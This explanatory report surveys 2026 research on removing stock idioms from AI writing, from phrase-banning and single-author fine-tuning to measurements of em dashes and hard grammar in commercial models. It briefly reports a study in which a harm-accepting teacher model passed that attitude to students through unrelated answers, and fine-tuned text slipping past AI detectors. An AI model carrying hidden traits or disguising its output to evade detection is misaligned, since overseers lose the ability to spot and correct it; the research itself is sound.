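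The researchers then told each model not to use its own 20 most frequent names. The retrained model now used "Fitzwilliam" most often, giving the name to 51 characters, while the original model gave it to 36. The researchers call this the balloon effect because suppressing some names makes others more common, much as squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

FTPO also roughly halved the concentration of stock sentence openings in English stories, but the most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before. One would expect this if the training texts were all in English.

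To avoid the balloon effect, the same researchers keep a running count of names across stories and reject any name that has become common. Across 19 models, the average chance of a shared name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. Most of the reduction came from having the model write the story with placeholders and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. The procedure uses 3.3 times as many tokens. Names are also easier to replace than other idioms because changing a name leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

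Paech warns on the download page for the 27-billion-parameter model, *gemma-3-27b-it-antislop*, that the method doesn't target "stylistic or thematic slop". It probably wouldn't remove the word-order patterns that Jang and colleagues used to identify a student model's teacher.

### A new source of style

A ban list removes phrases without giving the model another way to write. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* tested what happens when a model learns its style from a single author. Three AI models and writers from leading American creative writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. They all worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of their style and an outline of the content.

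For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write each passage from its description. They left the originals of the passages used in the test out of the training data.

Readers trained in creative writing and general readers then compared the AI passages with the human ones without knowing which was which. An odds ratio above 1 means that they favored AI:

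| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Fine-tuned AI chosen (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74 |
| Trained readers, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80 |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. With only two passages to choose from, the second number is the inverse of the first, so dividing by it squares the odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 1.87 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI passage 58 percent of the time. This is still a clear reversal, because they strongly preferred the human writing when the model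 was not fine-tuned.

The detection program Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted AI passages as AI-written, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. A second program, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained readers, cliché density accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between a prompted passage's high detection score and readers' dislike of it. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none.

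This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove the most recognizable signs of AI from a passage. It is weaker evidence about idioms, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage to the test, and a model trained on one novelist may well have favorite phrases of its own. Fine-tuning was also not the only difference between the two conditions, since the prompted passages came from three models and covered all 50 authors.

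Comparing many texts statistically can reveal repetition that readers of single passages miss. The blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) describes such a comparison for Qwen3 models fine-tuned on ordinary web text. The models' output still differed clearly from human samples, so training a model to imitate human text does not automatically remove the differences.

Training a model on an author's books costs a median of $81 per author, but it can lead to copying. The researchers found little overlap between their passages and the originals. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), however, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o reproduced substantial parts of published books word for word when given a plot summary, while ordinary GPT-4o did not. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that many of the writers were shaken to learn they had preferred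 AI text. Some then argued that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it.

### Reward models trained on expert edits

A copy of GPT-4o that writes like one novelist is of little use as a general assistant. A developer could instead keep the usual preference training but base it on different people's preferences. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) had 18 professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits, such as removing clichés and unnecessary explanations.

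Each edited paragraph forms a preference pair with its original, and the edited version counts as the better one. If an editor deletes an idiom, the pair records the deletion, whereas a rater comparing two answers that both contain the idiom has no way to remove it.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers trained reward models on 1,000 such pairs from an enlarged collection and tested the models on five sets of judgments about writing. The best model picked the preferred text 74.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 60.5 percent for a Skywork reward model and 40.9 percent for GPT-4o.

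The average combines very different results. On pairs of one human and one AI text, the new reward model was right 99.8 percent of the time, but Pangram, which only detects AI text, scored 100 percent. On pairs of human texts, the reward model was right 67.3 percent of the time. It may therefore have learned to recognize AI prose as much as good prose, though that would still help remove idioms. On ratings by ordinary users of LM Arena, a website for comparing models, it scored 51 percent, close to chance. Other models did only slightly better, so these ratings may be noisy, or the users' taste may differ from the experts'.

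The researchers then had a language model produce 20 revisions of each draft and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine professional writers ranked the picked revision against a randomly chosen one and the first draft. The picked revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Chakrabarty and colleagues still consider the results far from expert quality.

They used the reward model to choose among finished texts, but did not train a language model with it. No experiment from 2026 seems to have done so either. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains a writing reward model on pairs of answers. The worse answer in each pair responds to a version of the request with some requirements removed, so the reward model rewards following instructions more than good prose.

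*POLARIS* (2026) uses an AI judge for stories, with a scoring guide that covers clichés and recycled plots. It avoids trained reward models partly because they can become outdated as the language model's writing changes during training. Expert edits can also become outdated. Edits of GPT-4o's paragraphs show GPT-4o's faults, and a newer model with different idioms might need new edits.

### Would the removal last?

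No one seems to have published a test of whether the effects of FTPO or of training on one author survive another round of distillation or preference training. This would be easy to test on Paech's retrained Gemma, since it would only require training the model further and counting the banned phrases again. Paech recommends the 27-billion-parameter model as a base for further fine-tuning, but the download page includes no count taken after such training.

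Whether retraining removes a phrase probably depends largely on the new training data. Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" to answers to certain mathematics problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) varied how many of its SFT examples contained the phrase. The model never used the phrase when no example contained it, and otherwise its use depended on the mix of examples with and without it. New examples full of a banned phrase could therefore bring it back. A model trained on one author faces the same risk, since 200 answers from a new teacher were enough to replace a student's signature in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

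Preference training would use the retrained model as its reference model, which helps keep the phrase out. But a reward that still favors the phrase would work against this. In the invented example, FTPO left "Elara" at 3 percent. If each round of preference training multiplied the odds by 2.6, as in the earlier calculation for a slight preference, the name's probability would rise to about a third after three rounds.

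A habit may also return more easily if training has only suppressed it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied a network that had learned an artificial grammar and was then trained on text that left out some of its rules. The network soon stopped using those rules, but its internal representations changed much more slowly. FTPO is brief and, for Gemma, changes only the last five layers and the output layer, so it probably suppresses phrases more than it erases them. In the grammar experiment, though, the network mostly didn't start using the deleted rules again when given text that used them.

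The closest evidence on later preference training concerns decisions rather than wording. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept harm to people in business decisions and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science questions, and three smaller models, one of them also a Qwen model, were trained on the answers. These students tended to take on their teacher's attitude to harm, although the answers had nothing to do with safety. Later preference training made the students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of an ordinary teacher.

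The other teacher would have chosen differently at about 2 percent of the tokens in the answers. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the difference between the two groups of students by 29 percent for one student model and 59 percent for another. FTPO also changes a model's choices at relatively few points in a text, so a student might learn from those points to avoid a phrase.

A trained-in trait can fade over a longer chain of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and passed the preference on through ten generations, using only number sequences. Each generation started as a fresh copy of the original model. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, its student in 55.6 percent and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. If a model's tendency to avoid a phrase faded in the same way, a developer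 would have to repeat the removal every few generations. Ordinary text might preserve that tendency better than numbers do, because the phrase would be missing from the training examples.

When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed a trace of a preference for them. A banned phrase could likewise be absent under one prompt and appear under another, so a phrase count should cover several prompts.

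## Models released in 2026: fewer em dashes, but other habits remain

Paech and colleagues showed that retraining an open model can remove most of the phrases on a chosen list. In several commercial models that large developers released in the second half of 2026, the em dash has almost disappeared, but other habits have persisted or become more common. Outsiders can see only these results, not how the developers trained the models.

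### From em dashes to full stops

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The model-comparison website Arena checked its writing against that of its predecessor, Opus 5, using answers from August and September. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026) reports Arena's counts:

| Arena's measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
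| Average sentence length (words) | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Average answer length (words) | 453 | 481 |

An average Opus 5 answer therefore had about seven em dashes, while Opus 5.5 averaged one every two or three answers. This 95 percent fall is too large to be explained by differences in what users may have asked for in the two months, or by Opus 5.5 having been out for only four days when Arena posted the figures.

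Semicolons became rarer along with em dashes, and full stops probably replaced many of both. Per 1,000 words, Opus 5.5 used about 19 fewer em dashes and semicolons, and its shorter sentences mean about 17 more sentences (1,000 ÷ 10.03 − 1,000 ÷ 12.14). The two figures may be close partly by coincidence, since em dashes often come in pairs around an aside.

The digital marketing agency Graphite had the models write web articles and found an even steeper fall. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or one in about 67,000 words, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026). Arena's rate for Opus 5 is five times Graphite's, so how often a model uses em dashes depends heavily on what people ask it to write.

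In the agency's original study, *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) found that Opus 5 used em dashes in articles about as often as human writers did. The em dash was therefore not a distinctive habit of Opus 5 in articles, and Opus 5.5 now avoids a mark that people use normally. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used em dashes 88 percent less often than the human writers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also used them much less often.

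A developer aiming for the human rate of em dashes would have stopped reducing them well before the rate reached 0.015. Training that penalizes every em dash, or always prefers the answer with fewer, has no such target and can push the rate below the human one. Geng and colleagues' DPO experiment with headings overshot in a similar way. It is not known whether Anthropic used either kind of training.

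### Closer to human word use, with 2,548 idioms left

Graphite also tested whether the models' vocabulary as a whole had become more human. The October update to its *AI Tells* (2026) compares ten models with human articles written before ChatGPT, on 9,974 matched topics.

One of its measures, word-distribution divergence, compares how large a share of the text each word makes up in the model's articles and in the human ones. It is lower when the shares are more alike. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a standard measure of this kind:

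½ × Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ × Σ q × log₂(q / m)

Here p and q are a word's shares in the two collections, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if every word has the same share in both collections and 1 if the collections have no words in common. Graphite's exact formula may differ.

Common words affect such a measure much more than rare ones. If a common word makes up 6 percent of a model's text and 5 percent of human text, the difference adds about 0.0003 to the measure. A rare word that appears 26 times per million words in the model's text and once per million in human text adds only about 0.00001. The measure also ignores word order, so it largely misses patterns made of ordinary words, such as "not X but Y".

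Graphite's second measure counts "tells", which are words, short phrases and patterns with gaps that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers do, provided they are frequent enough to count reliably. Twice the human rate is a low threshold for an idiom, and one habit can count as several tells if a word and the phrases containing it all qualify.

| Graphite's measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
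|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Words, phrases and patterns at twice the human rate or more | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Mannered-prose score (human articles: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

Opus 5.5's divergence was 19 percent lower than Opus 5's, but it overused only 4 percent fewer items. Small corrections to common words can lower the divergence a good deal while thousands of rarer phrases stay overused. Opus 5.5 still used "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers and "rather than simply" 32 times as often.

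Astra shows that the best-known signs of AI writing reveal little about the rest of a model's prose. It used well-known idioms, a group that includes "delve" and "landscape", 29 percent less often than the human writers did. But it used corrective phrasing such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often, and its overall word use differed from theirs about twice as much as Opus 5.5's did.

"Mannered prose" means metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Claude Opus 5 scored the articles on 1,000 of the topics for mannered prose, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of those articles were its own, and a different judge might rank the models differently.

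According to Franzen, Graphite gave every model one fixed prompt, with no instruction to imitate human authors or avoid known idioms. This makes the comparison between models fairer, because differences in the prompt can't explain differences in the writing. But it also limits the counts to responses to that prompt. The human articles came from writers with many different assignments, so a phrase that suits Graphite's prompt could look overused because the models received that prompt thousands of times. Testing several prompts would show which of the 2,548 items appear regardless of the prompt. Others can download the articles to check Graphite's counts, but they would need new articles to test other prompts.

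### Shorter answers and a lower rating for naturalness

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, changed in a similar direction. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) reports a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Fable 5.2's answers were 43 percent shorter than Fable 5.1's, and em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one per 20 answers. Shorter answers alone would have reduced the rate only to about 3.6 per answer. Yet the estimated chance that Fable 5.2 would be judged more natural than Fable 5.1 was only 25 percent.

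The test, AA-PersonalityBench, gives each model the same 900 English questions without a system prompt, and each model then receives an Elo rating for each trait. Like a reward model's scores, Elo ratings are numbers derived from paired comparisons, and the gap between two ratings determines each model's chance of winning. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated about 191 points below another has a 25 percent chance of winning. The figure for Fable 5.2 is presumably estimated from ratings in this way, so a judge may not have compared the two models directly on every question.

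Artificial Analysis groups related traits into broader indexes. According to its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the company converts each rating to standard deviations from the average model, averages these values within an index, and ranks the models from 1 to 100. It doesn't state there whether people or an AI model make the underlying comparisons, which matters because AI judges often prefer different styles than people do.

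The other ratings suggest that Fable 5.2's answers became shorter by leaving out detail, not by fitting the same detail into fewer words. Its rank for information density fell from 100 to 55, and its index for informativeness fell from 96 to 47, though these figures are positions among the tested models, not amounts of information. Its rank rose from 36 to 86 for giving the answer first and from 60 to 86 for directness. An answer that starts with its conclusion and omits asides may sound more like a memo than like conversation, which could explain the low rating for naturalness. Removing nearly all the em dashes was not enough to make the model sound more natural to this judge.

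### Replaced or newly noticed?

When a model uses one idiom less, readers may notice others it already used, or the model may have developed new ones. Comparing how often a phrase appears in the earlier and later versions of the model can show which happened.

Some phrases became more common in the newer models, and others became rarer. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, while Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra.

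Many other idioms stayed. Druck found that 45 percent of the items on either Sol's or Astra's list were on both. The lists are about equally long, so about 62 percent of Sol's items were also on Astra's (2 × 0.45 ÷ 1.45). Some of the rest may have become only slightly less common, because a phrase that falls from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate drops off the list.

Opus 5 used the contrast "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did, and Opus 5.5 used another, "is more than a … it", 98 times as often. These may be two wordings of one habit that has persisted and become easier to notice now that there are fewer em dashes. But Graphite's examples for the two versions are different phrases, so they don't show whether Claude uses contrasts more or less often overall.

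*Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* gives the clearest example of direct substitution. In one programmer's records, Opus 5 used double hyphens in code comments where an earlier Claude model had used em dashes. The change also appeared within a single session when the programmer switched models. This kind of substitution probably doesn't explain Graphite's figures, since the agency counts both marks as em dashes.

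None of these comparisons shows that suppressing one idiom made another more common, which did happen with character names in the retrained Gemma. New training examples could have introduced "can help you" even if Anthropic had done nothing to reduce em dashes. Graphite's chief executive, Ethan Smith, told Franzen that the versions differ without getting steadily better or worse. That fits the GPT models better than Claude, whose count fell from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and was lower still in Opus 5 and 5.5.

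### Hard grammar made of ordinary words

A sentence can be hard to read even if every word in it is common, so counting single words can miss the difficulty. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. One is giving a nonliving subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as when an asymmetry "bites" or a conversation "is eating its own tail". Others include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), stacks of three or more nouns, relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate"), and long distances between grammatically linked words.

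The researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent large models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They added five small open models for comparison and used film subtitles, StackExchange posts and highly rated school essays as human baselines. All nine large models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often described things with verbs that normally take a living subject. In conversation, most also used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". Subtitles are an imperfect match for typed chat because they mostly record short spoken lines.

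To check whether the content required such sentences, the researchers had a program translate each one into Japanese and back. If a feature became rarer, roughly the same content could be expressed without it. In chat and coding, most features became rarer for most of the large models. Translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, which could produce the same result. However, the small Llama models' text changed much less, so translation doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

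Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the 95 percent intervals did not overlap. So its improvement goes beyond punctuation. But the samples are small, with ten chats, five coding sessions and 70 essays per model, and Clark and colleagues counted features rather than testing how well people understood these texts.

They suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards contributes to the problem, because an answer can pass the checking program without being readable, and length limits favor compressed wording. Consistent with this explanation, the differences between original and translated text in the Olmo family grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model.

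The researchers tested the idea on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most events had two correct phrasings of different lengths, for example with and without an optional "that". The reward penalized length, and in some runs they kept the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Without that second penalty, any penalty on length made the model choose the shorter phrasing almost every time, including in over 98 percent of cases for the two constructions with "that" used in training. With neither penalty, its preference for the shorter phrasing ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the random starting conditions. With the second penalty, the shift toward short phrasings was more gradual.

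The habit also spread to constructions absent from training, such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread less well to unrelated grammar, where only one of four constructions, the choice between possessive forms, showed the effect, and only when the model was free to move away from its original behavior.

The experiment shows that a penalty on length can change grammar without anyone asking for dense prose. It doesn't show that this happened to Claude or GPT, whose developers don't publish their rewards. It also didn't test stacked nouns or verbs such as "bites". Shorter answers aren't always denser, because a model can save words by leaving things out as well as by compressing them. Fable 5.2's answers became much shorter, but its rank for information density fell.

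### What the developers say they changed

Anthropic has described the intended result more than the method. According to the media company Every, Anthropic promised that Fable 5.1 would use less stock phrasing, write shorter updates and follow writing instructions more closely. Every's testers noticed fewer signs of AI in the writing, but the model still routinely exceeded requested word counts. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic said testers found that the model communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models. 爱范儿 reports that Anthropic has not explained which change in training reduced the em dashes.

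Druck told Franzen that developers probably have "targeted evals", tests for particular habits they want to remove. Opus 5.5's extremely low em dash rate in articles fits this guess. The fall in semicolons and hard-to-read grammar fits a broader push for short, plain sentences just as well, and Anthropic may have done both. OpenAI explained its goblin remedies in some detail, but neither it nor Google seems to have given a similar account of the em dash's decline in Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

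### Are incentives holding the prose back?

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, argues in *Why AI writing is mid* (Interconnects, from the time of GPT-5) that the way developers train models, and the markets they serve, keep the writing mediocre. In his view, style competes during preference training with goals such as helpfulness and honesty, which are easier to measure. Developers also optimize for an average user, which suppresses anything distinctive that only some readers like. Good prose can take longer to read, so people who want information quickly, or raters paid per answer, may pass over it. Models must also stay neutral on many subjects, while good writers often have strong opinions.

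He argues that no company will give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. He cites GPT-4.5, which by most accounts wrote a little better than other models. OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomical. He also expects that people will never read most of the text AI agents produce. Clark and colleagues' hypothesis suggests how this could affect style, since a reward that checks only the result does not train a model to write for a reader.

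The 2026 releases support the point about measurement. Em dashes, which are easy to count, almost vanished, while Astra still uses corrective phrasing, which is harder to measure, at 12 times the human rate. But difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, because "this matters" is also easy to count and remains very common in Opus 5.5.

The results also suggest that a model's style can improve without making it less capable. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for the most difficult tasks. Anthropic advertised the model's clearer communication in the same announcement as its lower price and higher speed, so at least one large developer sees some commercial value in how its models write. Lambert also lists a bias toward long answers among the problems. Fable 5.2's answers became much shorter, though Opus 5.5's grew slightly longer.

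Lambert, however, thinks the market wants clarity and brevity. Fable 5.2 largely fits his argument, since it became more direct and reached its answers sooner while its naturalness rating fell. He is mainly concerned with voice, the quality that makes prose recognizably someone's own, which none of the measurements covers. Druck told Franzen that Graphite's work doesn't measure quality either. A model could match human word frequencies perfectly and still produce uninteresting text.

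A model built only for writing, with its post-training redesigned from start to finish, would be a direct test. Lambert expects someone to commission one eventually and thinks it is affordable, but he doubts it would come close to the best human writers within a few years.
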